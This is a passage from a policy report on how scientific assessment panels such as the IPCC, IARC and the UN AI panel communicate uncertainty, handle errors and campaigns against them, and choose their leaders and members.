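Larger studies have found a similar pattern. Bojana Većkalov, Sandra Geiger and colleagues (2024) ran the experiment with 10,527 people in 27 countries. The 97% message raised perceptions of scientific agreement by about half a standard deviation, a moderate effect, but raised people's own beliefs in climate change by only about a tenth of a standard deviation. It had no direct effect on their support for public action. In 2022 Aart van Stekelenburg and colleagues combined 43 experiments on climate change, vaccines and genetically modified food. They also found a moderate effect on perceived consensus and a small one on beliefs.

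Telling people that experts agree therefore corrects their beliefs about what experts think, and changes their other beliefs a little. Even a small change could matter if the message reached millions of people. But the experiments used findings on which scientists overwhelmingly agree, so they don't show that a panel would gain anything by claiming agreement on a disputed question. If the dissenters later spoke up, the panel would probably lose more credibility than it had gained.

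### How readers respond to doubt and disagreement

Readers often misunderstand words for probability. David Budescu, Stephen Broomell and Han-Hui Por (2009) gave 223 volunteers sentences from IPCC reports and asked what probability each one expressed. The volunteers read "very likely" and "very unlikely" as much closer to 50% than the IPCC intended, even when they could consult the official definitions. Their interpretations also varied with their views on climate change. Their answers were closer to the intended meaning when the sentence gave the numerical range next to the word.

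Budescu and colleagues (2014) repeated the test with more than 10,000 people in 24 countries and 17 languages. The bias towards 50% appeared across the samples, and so did the benefit of printing the numbers. The finding is useful for the UN AI panel because translators have to find equivalents for the probability terms in six official languages, whereas "90–100%" needs no translation. These experiments tested members of the public, and officials who read assessments for a living may do better.

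Admitting uncertainty reduces trust less than many scientists fear, at least when they can quantify it. In five experiments with 5,780 people, including one on the BBC News website, Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues (2020) found that giving a numerical range reduced trust in a figure and its source only slightly, while vague verbal warnings about uncertainty reduced it more.

In a study of 1,174 Americans, Lauren Howe and colleagues (2019) found that people who read a best and worst case for sea-level rise alongside the most likely figure trusted the scientists more than those who read only the most likely figure. The gain in trust disappeared when the scientists added that storm surges made the full damage impossible to predict. Claims about loss of control over AI resemble this last case because nobody can give a reliable worst-case figure.

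Open disagreement between experts damages trust more than uncertainty about a number does. In a 2020 review of experiments, Abel Gustafson and Ronald Rice found that reporting error ranges tended to have positive effects or none, while reporting disagreement among scientists often had negative effects. In an experiment with 1,000 Americans, Michaël Aklin and Johannes Urpelainen (2014) found that even a modest amount of scientific dissent reduced support for environmental policy.

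Lower trust is sometimes the right response to disagreement within a panel. If half of the members doubt a finding, readers ought to rely on it less than if all of them accept it, and a government that spends money on the finding has a right to know about the doubts. This weakens the case that defenders of consensus can make from these results for settling a panel's differences in private. Most of these experiments also measured reactions to a single message, so we can't learn from them how officials would react to finding out, a year later, that a panel had known about a serious dispute and left it out.

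### How the two AI bodies report disagreement

The AI Safety Report was open about disagreement from the start. In the interim edition of May 2024, to which 75 experts contributed, Bengio and his co-authors wrote that they "continue to disagree on several questions, minor and major". They reported that some experts considered a slowdown in AI progress by far the most likely outcome, while others thought extremely rapid progress possible or likely. The edition also includes a section headed "Differing views".

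The first full edition, in January 2025, handled loss of control in the same way. It reported that some experts considered loss of control within the next several years implausible, while others considered it likely. A third group thought it had a modest likelihood but deserved attention because it would be so severe. This shows policymakers that the matter isn't settled. But "some" could mean a tenth of the field or half of it, so a handful of vocal researchers can seem as numerous as the mainstream.

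In its July 2026 report, the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI describes its mandate as documenting both consensus and disagreements. On loss of control, the panel records only the consensus. It writes that the risk "grows significantly" as AI systems gain more freedom to act, and that current oversight cannot adequately manage this. The passage doesn't state how confident the panel is or how high the risk is to begin with. Near the end, the panel gives examples of subjects on which it cannot yet draw confident conclusions. These include labour markets, the environment and the misuse of biology, but not loss of control.

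Other parts of the report describe disagreement better. The panel sets out how far economic forecasts diverge and explains that they rest on different assumptions about adoption and new kinds of work. It contrasts American data, which show falling employment among young workers in jobs exposed to AI, with Danish data that show almost no effect. It notes that experts dispute whether AI interference explains some recent election controversies. The members were able to describe a disagreement when they had published numbers or opposing studies to cite, and they could have cited surveys on loss of control but didn't.

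A week after the report came out, Tucker and colleagues at Umeå University wrote that the panel had presented a "smoothed broad consensus" despite its mandate, and that forty experts from different disciplines and regions should be expected to disagree. They asked the panel to set out competing scientific views with the basis for each, and to use calibrated language to show how strong the evidence was.

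Their criticism fits the passages on loss of control much better than those on the economy. They also slightly overstate the panel's disclaimer, quoting it as saying that no member endorses every point, when the panel wrote only that no member is expected to. The disclaimer is itself confusing, because it describes the members' agreement as "broad, but not unilateral", where the panel presumably meant "unanimous".

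UN official Amandeep Singh Gill made the preliminary report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI sound more certain than its own wording did. Gill, whose office coordinates the panel's secretariat, said in the panel's announcement that the realities the report described about unequal benefits were now "independently verified, and impossible to set aside". That is a strong claim for a preliminary report with no known outside review. Careful wording in an assessment won't help much if the people who promote it leave out the qualifications.

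The panel does not seem to have answered the Umeå group directly, but its later statements meet part of the complaint. At an event in New York on 21 September, its co-chair Yoshua Bengio separated what scientists know about AI risks from what they can only "plausibly extrapolate", where he said experts still disagree (The Straits Times, *UN AI experts warn against ‘apocalyptic’ rhetoric on risks*, 2026). He called for a global discussion of both the uncertainty and the severity of the risks. Joëlle Barral, a panel member who works at Google DeepMind, also urged scientists to distinguish what they know from what they don't.

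The brief that the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI released that day follows this approach. According to the panel, it separates what the Hugging Face incident showed from what might happen with more capable agents. The July report had not made that distinction as clearly. The brief does not predict a severe loss of control, nor does it treat the uncertainty as evidence that people will stay in control. But the panel's announcement does not include confidence levels or indicate whether any of the 40 members disagreed.

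Before each report, the panel could easily measure agreement by asking its members to rate their confidence in the main findings anonymously. It could then publish the counts, for example that 36 had high confidence in a finding and four had low confidence. Anonymity would make it easier for a member to disagree with a famous co-chair or an employer. The counts would not show what researchers outside the panel think. A government that disliked a finding would quote the four, but it would then have to explain why it preferred their view to that of the other 36.

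## How panels have survived errors and campaigns against them

Neither of the two AI assessment bodies has yet had to admit a serious error or defend its authors against accusations of fraud. The IPCC has had to do both. The International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), the World Health Organization's cancer agency, has spent years defending its verdict on one weedkiller. In all these disputes, critics attacked how the experts had worked as well as what they had found. Anyone can understand the charge that a scientist changed a chapter after governments had accepted it, even though few outsiders can challenge a climate model.

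### The chapter altered in 1995

In November 1995 governments met in Madrid to approve the summary of the IPCC's second report on the physical climate. They agreed that "the balance of evidence" suggested a discernible human influence on the climate. That conclusion rested mainly on Chapter 8 of the report, whose lead author was Benjamin Santer, an atmospheric scientist at a US government laboratory. After the meeting, Santer revised the chapter in response to comments from governments and other scientists. He also removed its closing summary because the other chapters did not have one.

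The Global Climate Coalition, a lobby group for energy and car companies, accused the IPCC of "scientific cleansing". In June 1996 Frederick Seitz, a former president of the US National Academy of Sciences, wrote in the *Wall Street Journal* that he had never seen a more disturbing corruption of peer review. He listed sentences missing from the published chapter, including one that stated no study had clearly attributed the observed changes to greenhouse gases. Santer and 40 other scientists replied that IPCC procedure had required the revisions and that the chapter still discussed the uncertainties at length.

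Paul Edwards and Stephen Schneider, who was a long-standing IPCC author and hardly neutral, concluded in a 2001 study that Santer had broken no rule. But the rules of the time didn't clearly set out how authors could change a chapter after governments had accepted it, so Seitz could present ordinary editing as tampering.

Beck and Siebenhüner see this as a new kind of attack, because earlier critics had mostly disputed the IPCC's findings, not the legitimacy of its procedures. The IPCC rewrote those procedures in 1999 and added review editors. It now requires authors to provide a written list of post-approval changes, which would have answered much of Seitz's complaint. The formal rules made the IPCC harder to attack but left its scientists less room to organise their own work.

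Governments used the report despite the campaign. Most ministers at the UN climate talks in Geneva endorsed it in July 1996, a month after Seitz's article.

### The stolen emails of 2009

In November 2009, shortly before a climate summit in Copenhagen, someone broke into a server at the University of East Anglia in England and published more than a thousand emails and other documents. Critics called the affair "Climategate". *Climategate, Public Opinion, and the Loss of Trust* (Leiserowitz, Maibach and colleagues, 2012) recounts how these critics accused climate scientists of exaggerating warming, suppressing research they disagreed with and conspiring to delete messages requested under freedom of information law.

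In a 2004 email, Phil Jones, the director of the university's Climatic Research Unit, promised a colleague to keep two papers he thought poor out of the IPCC's next report, even if that meant redefining peer-reviewed literature. The report cited both papers anyway. In 2010 an inquiry led by Muir Russell, a retired civil servant, found no evidence that Jones and his colleagues had undermined the IPCC's conclusions, but it criticised them and their university for a consistent lack of openness.

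Here the IPCC's existing safeguards seem to have worked. Several people write each chapter and many others review it, so even an influential author can't easily keep a published paper out. But this was hard to explain to the public while the emails were in the news. Penn State University, the British Parliament, the US Environmental Protection Agency and others held inquiries. All of them accepted the IPCC's basic conclusions about human influence on the climate, according to *Underwriting the Future of Climate Science*, an October 2010 Project Syndicate commentary. Before most of the inquiries had reported, the IPCC also had to explain a real mistake.

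### How the glacier error passed review

The IPCC's 2007 report on the effects of climate change was 938 pages long. A paragraph in its chapter on Asia gave a very high likelihood that Himalayan glaciers would disappear by 2035 or sooner if the Earth kept warming at its current rate. The next sentence projected that the glaciers would still cover 100,000 square kilometres in 2035.

The panel cited a 2005 report by the environmental group WWF, which had taken the date from a magazine article based on an interview with an Indian glaciologist. MIT Technology Review's *Climate Change Authority Admits Mistake* (2010) noted that the claim rested on news reports rather than peer-reviewed research. The area figure seems to come from a Russian estimate for all glaciers outside the polar regions, which gave the date as 2350.

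In *Climate change assessments* (2010), the InterAcademy Council, a body set up by the world's science academies, used the IPCC's published review comments to trace how the paragraph had got through review.

| Stage | What reviewers wrote | What the authors did |
|---|---|---|
| First draft | Six experts reviewed the section and none criticised it | No change needed |
| Second draft | One expert pointed out that glaciers could not both disappear and cover 100,000 km² | Kept the text and noted "Missed to clarify this one" |
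| Second draft | Another cited research suggesting that some glaciers in the western Himalaya were growing | Replied that they could not get hold of the papers and would consider them for the final version |
| Second draft | An IPCC staff member found only one reference in the whole section | Replied that they had added more |
| Draft summary | India's government called the conclusion "very drastic" and asked for a reference or a deletion | Removed the boxes on each region and shortened the text |

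The Indian comment suggests that governments do not always weaken good science. It may have helped keep the date out of the summary for policymakers, but nobody used it to correct the chapter, and a longer technical summary repeated part of the claim.

The volunteer authors had to read 882 comments from experts on the first draft of the Asia chapter, and another 671 from experts and governments on the second. Still, the rules already required authors to check the quality of sources that weren't peer-reviewed, and required review editors to make sure that authors dealt with comments. In Marder's *Review Puts U.N. Climate Panel on the Hot Seat* (2010), Harold Shapiro, the economist who chaired the InterAcademy Council's review committee, said that authors didn't always identify which studies were peer-reviewed, as the IPCC's own policies required.

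### The IPCC's first response

The IPCC's chair, Rajendra Pachauri, made the error more damaging. In late 2009 India's environment ministry published a paper questioning whether warming was causing the Himalayan glaciers to retreat, and Pachauri dismissed it as "voodoo science". The Texas climatologist John Nielsen-Gammon publicly explained the IPCC's mistake in December, according to RealClimate's *The IPCC is not infallible (shock!)* (2010), but the IPCC did not acknowledge it until 20 January 2010.

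In its statement that day, the IPCC (2010) first defended a broader conclusion about glaciers and water as "robust, appropriate, and entirely consistent with the underlying science". It then conceded that one paragraph contained "poorly substantiated estimates" and regretted that the authors had not applied its standards properly. The statement did not mention 2035, supply a better estimate or plainly admit that the claim was false. *Glacier alarm 'regrettable error'* (Nair, 2010) reported that three days later Pachauri called it "a regrettable error" but refused to resign.

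The IPCC lacked people whose job was to deal with such a crisis. Its secretariat had ten staff, its governments made major decisions once a year, and its bureau of elected officers met too seldom to respond in the meantime. Gary Yohe, an economist and IPCC author, told Marder that a full-time director could have answered quickly instead of letting the mistake "fester".

### What the InterAcademy Council examined

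In March 2010, UN Secretary-General Ban Ki-moon and Pachauri asked the InterAcademy Council to review the IPCC. The council, rather than either of them, appointed the 12-member review committee, which took evidence from more than 400 people, including the political scientist Roger Pielke Jr. and other critics of the IPCC. The review was not entirely independent of the IPCC, because the UN Environment Programme, one of the panel's two founders, paid for it under a $950,000 contract. Seven governments and the World Meteorological Organization, the other founder, also contributed.

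The committee examined the IPCC's procedures and management but did not reassess climate science. Its terms of reference covered how the IPCC checks data, uses literature that has not been peer reviewed, handles dissenting views, corrects errors in published reports, and communicates with the public (IPCC, 2010).

In August the InterAcademy Council concluded that the assessment process had been successful overall but that the IPCC's management had not kept up with its work. It recommended an executive committee, ideally with no more than 12 members, to act between plenaries and approve minor corrections. The committee would include three independent members, some of them from outside climate science. A senior scientist would run the secretariat as executive director. At the time, the chair could serve two terms of about six years each. The council recommended limiting the chair, the director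 and the working groups' co-chairs to one assessment so that each report would have new leaders. It also called for a strict conflict-of-interest policy for everyone responsible for a report's content, including authors.

The committee rejected a ban on grey literature, meaning reports and data published outside peer-reviewed journals. An analysis of the IPCC's 2001 assessment had found that journal articles made up 84% of the references on the physical climate but only 36% of those on limiting climate change, where company reports and figures from energy agencies are often the best evidence available. The committee asked for clearer guidance on which sources are unacceptable, and for reports to flag references that had not been peer reviewed.

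The committee's criticism of how the 2007 report expressed uncertainty was more serious. The three working groups had each used a different scale, and the group on the effects of climate change had assigned "high confidence" to claims with little evidence behind them. It had also worded some claims so vaguely that nobody could refute them, which made high confidence easy to assign. The committee wanted every group to describe the amount of evidence and the level of agreement, and to give probabilities only for well-defined outcomes with enough evidence.

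### What governments adopted and refused

Governments began to act on the advice in October 2010. At a meeting in Abu Dhabi in May 2011, they set up an executive committee, adopted a conflict of interest policy and changed several rules of procedure (IISD, 2011).

| Advice | Result |
|---|---|
| Executive committee with three independent members | Altered: the IPCC's elected officers fill the seats, with senior staff as advisers |
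| Executive director | Refused: a secretary still runs the secretariat |
| One assessment per chair and co-chair | Largely adopted for later elections |
| Conflict of interest policy | Adopted, with a committee to apply it |
| Clearer rules on grey literature | Adopted, but reference lists do not flag sources without peer review |
| Consistent language on uncertainty | Largely adopted in the 2010 guidance to authors |
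| A way to correct published errors | Adopted as a written protocol in 2011 |

The error protocol lets anyone report a suspected mistake. The officers responsible for the report then decide, with its authors, whether to publish a correction. The protocol covers only mistakes the authors could have avoided with the information they had at the time, so critics can't use it to reopen a scientific disagreement or demand updates.

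In *Statement by IAC*, the InterAcademy Council's leaders were pleased that governments had adopted so many of their recommendations. Beck and Siebenhüner, however, describe the changes as incremental. They argue that the IPCC made its procedures clearer to the scientists and governments already involved but did little to become more accountable to the public.

The table supports both judgements. Governments accepted nearly all the advice that tightened the rules for scientists, but rejected or weakened the proposals that would have given power to an executive director or to outsiders. The conflict of interest committee has the same limitation, since most of its members are the IPCC's own officers. It is at least active. IPCC (2025) minutes record that its chair questioned whether members of one of the IPCC's elected bodies should also write a report that the body oversees. The committee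 also reported to governments in March 2026, at a session where they were again reviewing the IPCC's procedures (Earth Negotiations Bulletin (2026)).

### What happened to public trust

Leiserowitz and colleagues surveyed 2,164 American adults in October and November 2008, and another 1,001 from late December 2009 to early January 2010. They compared the results with a survey from May 2011.

| Share of Americans who | Late 2008 | Around New Year 2010 | May 2011 |
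|---|---|---|---|
| Thought global warming was happening | 71% | 57% | 64% |
| Thought people were the main cause | 57% | 47% | 47% |
| Were somewhat or very worried | 63% | 50% | 52% |
| Trusted scientists on global warming | 83% | 74% | 76% |

The emails can explain only part of the decline, since just 29% of respondents had heard of them. Among those who had followed the story, 53%, or about one in eight American adults, said they trusted climate scientists less. This loss of trust was reported by 80% of the conservatives who had followed the story, compared with 9% of the liberals.

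Leiserowitz and colleagues identify several other causes. Unemployment had risen to 10%, newspapers were covering climate change much less than in 2007, and December 2009 was unusually cold and snowy. Other polls had recorded a decline in concern months before the theft. The survey also ended more than two weeks before the IPCC admitted the glacier error, so it provides almost no evidence about the damage from that mistake.

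*Trust in Scientists*, by Stanford University's Political Psychology Research Group, found no lasting loss of trust. In its surveys, 72% of Americans at least moderately trusted scientists' statements about the environment in 2006, and 74% did in 2020. In June 2010, about a quarter remembered hearing of mistakes in the IPCC's report, but 81% of those people could not recall any details. Only 9% of Americans said the emails showed that climate scientists were untrustworthy, and 13% thought people shouldn't trust IPCC reports. The two sets of surveys are compatible, because trust could have fallen temporarily between 2006 and 2020.

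People with a professional interest in the emails may have reacted more strongly. *"Climategate" Undermined Belief in Global Warming Among Many American TV Meteorologists*, by Maibach, Witte and Wilson, found that American weathercasters who had followed the email story gave the IPCC an average trust score of 2.2, against 2.7 among those who hadn't. But those who already distrusted the IPCC may have followed the story more closely, and the paper also found that political ideology strongly influenced the response.

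The IPCC's reforms can't explain the recovery in these surveys. Between January 2010 and May 2011, trust in scientists rose by only two points, which is within the margin of error, while the belief that warming was happening recovered by seven. The IPCC didn't adopt its main reforms until mid-May 2011, and few Americans would have heard of them. Fading news coverage is a likelier cause, though Leiserowitz and colleagues did not test it.

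The surveys also covered only Americans, while the IPCC writes for governments. Governments kept the IPCC going, approved its next full assessment in 2013 and 2014, and drew on it when they negotiated the Paris Agreement. The reforms may have helped governments defend the IPCC at home, but no study has isolated that effect.

### Whether quality control failed again

Pielke supports scientific assessments in principle. But in *IPCC at the Crossroads* (2025), published in his newsletter The Honest Broker, he argues that quality control failed again in the sixth assessment of 2021 to 2023. He considers the volume on the physical climate mostly sound, but calls the one on the effects of climate change "deeply politicized and unreliable".

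Pielke's main example is hurricane damage. Researchers adjust past losses for growth in population and wealth to see whether storms have become more destructive. The physical climate volume cited one study that found an increase and, he complains, omitted eight that did not. He wrote or co-wrote four of the eight, so he has the expertise to notice the omission and a stake in it. However, the same passage reported that the number of hurricanes reaching the US coast shows no trend, and the volume on effects cited one of the eight.

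The volume on limiting climate change contains a clearer breach of the IPCC's rules, which exclude blogs as sources. It relied on a blog post to support the continued use of a very high emissions scenario and left the post out of its reference list. Pielke adds that about 18% of the citations in one section on tropical storms refer to papers by five of the chapter's authors. That figure is harder to interpret, because the IPCC chooses authors who have published a lot in their field.

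The IPCC does not seem to have answered the article point by point, but earlier publications address some of its points. Aslak Grinsted and colleagues, whose hurricane study Pielke criticises, argued in 2019 that their method detects a trend that older methods miss. The IPCC's physical climate volume called the high emissions in the scenario unlikely, given recent changes in the energy sector. Neither publication explains why the IPCC's authors left out most of the conflicting hurricane studies.

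The blog post shows that authors can still ignore a rule on sources that the IPCC tightened because of the glacier error. Ignoring it did less harm this time because the post came from two climate scientists and did not produce a false prediction. Pielke's figures point to a larger problem. The IPCC's first assessment cited more than 60% of the published literature on climate change, but the fifth cited only about 20%. Authors have to choose what to read, and a reviewer can't easily detect a bias in what they leave out.

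### The cancer agency and glyphosate

In March 2015, 17 experts convened by IARC classified glyphosate, the world's most widely used weedkiller, as "probably carcinogenic to humans". They found limited evidence of cancer in people, sufficient evidence in laboratory animals and strong evidence that the chemical can damage DNA. In November, the European Food Safety Authority concluded that glyphosate was unlikely to cause cancer in people.

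The conflict arose partly because the bodies asked different questions. IARC assesses hazard, which is whether a substance can cause cancer at some level of exposure, while most regulators also assess risk, which is the chance of harm at the levels people encounter. IARC considers only publicly available evidence, whereas European regulators also used unpublished company studies. But the European authority assessed hazard too, so its disagreement with IARC was also about the evidence.

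Documents released in lawsuits show that before the experts met, Monsanto, which sold glyphosate as Roundup, had planned to "orchestrate outcry" over the decision. Some criticisms still deserved an answer. Reuters reported in 2017 that the group's chair, Aaron Blair, had known of unpublished data from a study of American farm workers that showed no link between glyphosate and cancer. IARC replied that its rules excluded unpublished data. The study, which covered about 54,000 people, was published later that year and found no overall association with the cancer that most concerned IARC.

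Reuters also compared a draft of IARC's assessment with the final version and found ten changes that removed or replaced findings of no link to cancer. IARC answered that experts normally revise drafts during their meeting, and that it keeps the drafts confidential so that the experts can speak freely. The accusation closely resembled the one against Santer, but outsiders could not check IARC's explanation against a record of comments and replies. Others pointed out that Christopher Portier, an invited specialist at the meeting, later worked for lawyers suing Monsanto. IARC's rules did not allow invited specialists to draft the text or take part in the evaluation.

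American politicians then threatened IARC's funding. In 2016 the chair of a US House of Representatives committee asked the National Institutes of Health to explain its grants to IARC. In December 2017 Lamar Smith, who chaired the House science committee, warned IARC's director that Congress might reconsider the funding, and held a hearing two months later. The US National Cancer Institute kept supporting the programme, and IARC did not change its classification of glyphosate.

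In January 2019 IARC revised its assessment rules for the first time since 2006. The new rules require more systematic literature searches, closer scrutiny of how studies measured people's exposure, and a more consistent approach to evidence on how chemicals cause cancer. They also explain more clearly that a classification describes hazard, not risk. IARC still did not publish its drafts or accept unpublished company data. After 13 years the rules were due for some revision anyway, so the campaign was probably only one cause.

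### Safeguards before and after each crisis

| Crisis | Safeguards already in place | Safeguards added afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Altered chapter, 1995 | Expert and government review | Review editors and more formal procedures |
| Stolen emails, 2009 | Joint authorship, review editors, published comments | A communications strategy |
| Glacier error, 2010 | The same, plus rules on grey literature | Error protocol, executive committee, conflict of interest policy, clearer rules on sources |
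| Glyphosate, 2015 | Public evidence only, published criteria, declarations of interest | More systematic review and a clearer statement about hazard |

The older safeguards protected the main findings better than they protected the institutions' reputations. The glacier paragraph was wrong, but the IPCC's central conclusions drew on many independent studies and did not depend on it. The IPCC was slow to say so because it had no procedure for correcting published reports and nobody clearly responsible for answering critics.

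In the glacier case, publishing the review record embarrassed the IPCC by showing the warnings its authors had missed. It also allowed the InterAcademy Council to find the cause within months and recommend specific changes. By early October 2026, the UN AI panel had published neither a review record for its July report nor a procedure for correcting errors. If a critic found a mistake in that report, the panel would have to decide how to investigate and correct it while defending itself in public.

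## Disputes over who leads and who sits on a panel

Disputes about a panel's leaders and members can damage its legitimacy even when nobody has found a mistake in its reports. Rajendra Pachauri stayed on as chair of the IPCC for five years after it admitted the glacier error, then resigned over an allegation unrelated to climate science.

### How governments elect the IPCC's leaders

The IPCC's member governments elect a bureau of 34 people, made up of the chair, three vice-chairs, and the officers of the working groups and of a task force on emissions inventories. Under the current rules (IPCC, 2022), only governments can nominate candidates. They should submit nominations in writing at least a month before the election meeting, but they can also propose someone during it. Every candidate has to disclose conflicts of interest.

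Each government present has one vote, which it casts in secret. A candidate needs more than half of the valid votes to win, and if nobody gets that many, the top two go into a run-off.

The chair does not represent a region. Of the other 33 seats, Europe has eight, Africa seven, Asia six, and the three remaining regions four each. Once a region has filled its seats, its other candidates drop out of later ballots. Each working group has two co-chairs, one of them from a developing country. At least one co-chair must come from a country ready to host the group's support staff, which probably favours richer countries.

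### Watson's defeat in 2002

Few of these rules existed when Robert Watson, an atmospheric scientist who had chaired the IPCC for five years, sought another term in 2002. He had spoken out about the dangers of fossil fuels and worked in the Clinton White House.

On 6 February 2001, less than three weeks after George W. Bush became president, Randy Randol of ExxonMobil's Washington office faxed the White House a memo, *Global Climate Science-Issues for 2001* (Randol, 2001). It contains the question "Can Watson be replaced now at the request of the U.S.?" and accuses Watson of previewing the IPCC's next report at a climate conference to win publicity for his "personal agenda". ExxonMobil told BBC News that none of its employees had written the memo, and that the company had only passed it on and had no official position on who should be chair.

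The United States did not renominate Watson. By the deadline of 15 March 2002, the IPCC had received only India's nomination of Pachauri, an energy economist, according to Giles (2002). But the IPCC had no clear nomination procedure, so its secretariat could keep accepting names, and other industrialised countries later nominated Watson. On 19 April Pachauri won by 76 votes to 49. CBS News' *U.S. Scientist Booted Off Climate Panel* reports that seven governments voted for José Goldemberg, a Brazilian who had entered the race that week.

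Delegates gave three reasons for the American vote, according to Physics Today's *Watson Dumped from Climate Panel* (2002). It improved relations with India, it let Washington claim to be supporting developing countries, and the IPCC would have less influence in American politics without an American chair. The memo had suggested adding Harlan Watson to the American climate team. Watson, who led the US delegation, told reporters that he gave no weight to any campaign and that developing countries deserved a chance.

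This sequence of events is consistent with oil industry influence on the US government, but it doesn't show that the industry chose the IPCC's chair. The memo raises Watson's replacement as a question but doesn't include it in its recommendations. Pachauri would have won without the American vote, although American support may have swayed other governments. Many developing countries had their own reasons for wanting him.

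The change did not interrupt the IPCC's assessments. The panel had completed its third in 2001 and published its fourth in 2007. The losing side also accepted the result. Watson promised to support his successor (IPCC, *Session elects new Bureau and Bureau of Task Force on Inventories*, 2002). The British government, which had backed him strongly, told the House of Lords that the IPCC would be in good hands (Hansard, 2002).

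By 2004 the IPCC was drafting formal election rules, including a procedure for replacing officers who left early (IPCC, 2004). Governments adopted the rules in 2006 and needed the replacement procedure in 2015.

### Pressure on Pachauri in 2010

Governments re-elected Pachauri as IPCC chair by acclamation in September 2008 (IISD, 2008). Less than two years later, the InterAcademy Council's review recommended limiting each chair to one assessment, when Pachauri was already working on his second. According to Inside Climate News' *IPCC Procedures Get Tough Rebuke from Distinguished Panel*, the head of the review, Harold Shapiro, insisted that the advice had nothing to do with Pachauri. The political scientist Roger Pielke Jr. wrote that Pachauri had to step down if the review was to mean anything.

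Pachauri replied that the advice was meant for the future and that governments had elected him to continue with the fifth assessment. He added that the plenary would discuss the issue that October. Governments let him stay and applied the limit to later chairs. The IPCC's election rules cover a chair who resigns or becomes unable to serve, but they do not include a way to vote one out.

Governments and observer organisations nominated 3,598 experts for 831 places on the assessment, so the IPCC was not short of willing scientists despite the controversy. It finished all four parts between September 2013 and November 2014. Keeping Pachauri may still have harmed trust in the reports, because critics could go on citing his first response to the glacier error, but nobody has measured by how much.

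### Pachauri's resignation in 2015

In February 2015 a subordinate accused Pachauri of sexual harassment. He denied it and said someone had hacked his emails and phone, according to *UN climate panel head steps down amid sex claims* (2015). He resigned on 24 February, the day an IPCC plenary opened in Nairobi.

The bureau met before the plenary began. According to the IPCC's minutes (2015), Ismail El Gizouli, a vice-chair from Sudan, opened the meeting but stepped aside because his colleagues might choose him as acting chair. Achim Steiner, the head of the UN Environment Programme, ran the discussion. The bureau named El Gizouli acting chair the same day.

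The procedure required governments to elect a new chair at the next plenary, which was about to start. But an election is valid only if a majority of the IPCC's members are present with accepted credentials, and the bureau saw no way to reach that number by the end of the week. It recommended that El Gizouli continue until the election already planned for October, and he did.

The Nairobi plenary still settled the size and structure of the next bureau, adding two seats for Africa and one for Asia. In October governments elected Hoesung Lee, a South Korean economist, as chair. Climate Home News (2015) reported that 134 countries took part and voting started three hours late because some delegates distrusted a new electronic system and the organisers went back to paper.

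Pachauri's resignation did not disrupt the assessment work, but the timing was lucky. The IPCC (2015) noted in its announcement that it had completed the fifth assessment the previous November and that his term had only eight months left. If he had resigned in late 2013, the working groups could probably have continued under their own co-chairs, but an acting chair would have had to oversee the synthesis of their findings.

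### The election of 2023

Four candidates stood for IPCC chair in Nairobi in July 2023. Women ran for the post for the first time, according to Daily Maverick's *UK professor Jim Skea elected chair of Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change* (2023).

| Candidate | First ballot | Run-off |
|---|---|---|
| Jim Skea (UK) | 64 | 90 |
| Thelma Krug (Brazil) | 50 | 69 |
| Jean-Pascal van Ypersele (Belgium) | 24 | – |
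| Debra Roberts (South Africa) | 19 | – |

Many delegates welcomed Skea's victory. The elections for the other posts caused more trouble, as the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 25–28 July 2023* (2023) describes. Governments had 46 posts to fill, including seats on the inventories task force. Each result could make some candidates ineligible because of the regional limits, so staff had to keep printing new ballot papers. The plenary held more than 45 ballots, most of which took at least an hour, and finished shortly before 1 a.m. on Saturday.

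More than 150 governments voted in the early ballots, but only 81 cast valid votes in the last one, after many delegates from developing countries had left to catch flights. Rules meant to give every region a fair share of the posts therefore helped exclude some governments from the vote.

The rules also set no quota for women. Roberts lost a run-off for vice-chair to Ladislaus Chang'a of Tanzania, and then could not run for another vice-chair post because Africa already held one. The number of women in the top 12 posts fell from four to three.

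No report was affected, because the IPCC had completed its sixth assessment in March. But these elections decided who would lead the whole next assessment, so a government that left early missed decisions that would last for years.

### Balance among the authors

Adam Standring reviews research on the backgrounds of IPCC authors in a chapter from Part II of De Pryck and Hulme's (2022) book on the IPCC. In 1990 nearly all the authors were men from North America and western Europe. The share of women has grown since, but they remain a minority, especially in senior roles.

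Authors from the Global South now make up a little over a third of IPCC authors, although about three-quarters of the world's people live there. Much of the increase came from countries such as Brazil, China and India, which lobbied for more places. Low-income and lower-middle-income countries supplied only 14% of authors for the sixth assessment. The working group on the physical climate long had fewer authors from the South than the other two groups.

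Counting authors by country can be misleading. Esteve Corbera and colleagues found in 2016 that authors listed under the Global South often belonged to academic and professional networks based in the North. Some governments also screen applicants before sending names to the IPCC and may prefer scientists who agree with their policies.

Researchers know less about the balance of disciplines. Several studies find that natural scientists and economists have had more influence than sociologists or human geographers. Standring adds that most studies do not examine whether authors from different disciplines approach climate change in the same way. The IPCC can easily check an author team's nationalities, but a team from ten countries may share one view of which evidence matters.

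Standring argues that governments accept IPCC reports partly because they believe the authors represent a range of views, including those of the Global South. One IPCC contributor said half a dozen white European men could write a good report, but "it would have a fraction of the impact".

A panel's balance plausibly affects how governments receive its findings, and early complaints from developing countries about the IPCC support this. But interviews with insiders can't show how much balance matters, because governments never receive the same findings from a less balanced team. Balance can also change the findings themselves, as it did when scientists from developing countries pressed the IPCC to study adaptation.

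Nearly half of the UN AI panel's members are women, and the panel started with a better balance than the IPCC. But Corbera's warning still applies. For example, the member who leads Microsoft's laboratory in Kenya adds to the representation of both Africa and American technology companies.

### Choosing the UN AI panel's leaders and members

Governments have no vote on who leads the UN AI panel. Its members elected Bengio and Ressa as co-chairs, under a rule that requires one from a developed country and one from a developing country. Britain proposed a similar arrangement for the IPCC in 2002, with Watson and Pachauri as joint chairs. India and other developing countries rejected it because it came at the last minute and would have saved Watson, the incumbent, who was about to lose. Shared leadership was easier to accept on the UN panel because nobody yet held the post.

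A government that dislikes Bengio therefore can't gather votes against him as Watson's opponents did. It would have to wait until the members' terms end in February 2029 and try to keep him off the next list, or persuade the General Assembly to change the panel's mandate. The panel's leaders are harder for governments to replace than the IPCC's, but governments have less reason to feel they chose them.

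Governments can vote on the members, but in February 2026 they had to accept or reject all 40 together. Ukraine objected to the expert nominated by Russia, saying he had close links with Russian institutions and managed a leading state-owned bank (United Nations). The panel's list describes the only Russian member, Andrei Neznamov, as a managing director at Sberbank, a less powerful position than running the bank. Ukraine could not vote against him alone, so it abstained on the whole list, even though it had joined the European Union's statement welcoming the panel.

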